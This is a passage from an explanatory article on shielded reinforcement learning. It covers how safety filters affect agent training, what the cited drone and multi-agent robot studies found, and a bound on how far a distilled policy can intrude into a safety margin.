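The agent learned to succeed without a shield almost entirely because of the penalty. Adding the shield during training raised the unshielded success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, though it also prevented violations while the agent learned. Even the best unshielded policy failed in about 7 per cent of environments, compared with 1 per cent when the shield was on.

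In drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, larger penalties reduced the number of violations agents committed without the shield, but every agent still committed some, including those whose return hardly changed. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the shield.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger experiment in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, using four types of shield and ten random seeds per setting, and tested them with the shield on and off. They concluded that agents trained with a shield always risk becoming dependent on it, although PPO benefited more from shielded training than SAC did.

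A low override rate does not make it safe to remove the shield. If an agent proposes an unsafe action on 1 per cent of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one in a 200-step episode is 87 per cent. The agent also never learned how to recover from the states just beyond the safety boundary, because the shield kept it away from them.

### Teaching the policy what the shield would do

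*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) addresses this lack of experience. The agents are simulated robots that must cross a shared space without colliding. During training, a central shield corrects the whole team's actions. This takes a lot of computation for large teams, so the aim is to deploy the robots without the shield.

One method creates artificial states in which robots are about to collide and trains the policy to copy the action the shield would output in each. No robot has to enter these states, so training stays free of collisions. Similar imitation can arise by accident when a learner records executed actions, but here the designer chooses the states and how heavily to weight the imitation.

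The table shows results without the shield, with three robots and four obstacles, over 300 episodes per method. SAC and implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions, are both off-policy, so these results are indirect evidence about PPO.

| Training, all with the shield | Episodes with a collision | Robots reaching their goal |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| SAC with Yang and colleagues' penalty | 44.0% | 11.4% |
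| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 93.4% |

The penalty more than halved the collisions, but most robots no longer reached their goals, even with the shield back on. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages a robot from approaching any obstacle or other robot, which it must do on every route through a crowded crossing. The penalty worked well with a single robot, which collided in at most 4 per cent of episodes.

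They also prove how far an error in copying the shield can lead a robot astray. Let $h$ be the distance to a collision minus a safety margin. The shield lets $h$ shrink no faster than $\alpha h$ per second. If the learned policy never exceeds this rate by more than $\bar\nu$, and the robot starts with $h \ge 0$, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at every step. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and an excess of at most 0.1 metres per second, a robot can intrude at most 5 centimetres into the margin, however long it runs. This applies to robots that control their velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration, as in the table, the corresponding bound has an extra term that can use up most of the margin, so they rely on tests instead.

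The guarantee also requires the artificial states to cover the states the robots encounter in use. When the same policies controlled 16 robots in a space with two obstacles, collisions occurred in 7 per cent of episodes for implicit Q-learning with distillation and 13 per cent for SAC with distillation. Without distillation, collisions occurred in every episode for both methods.
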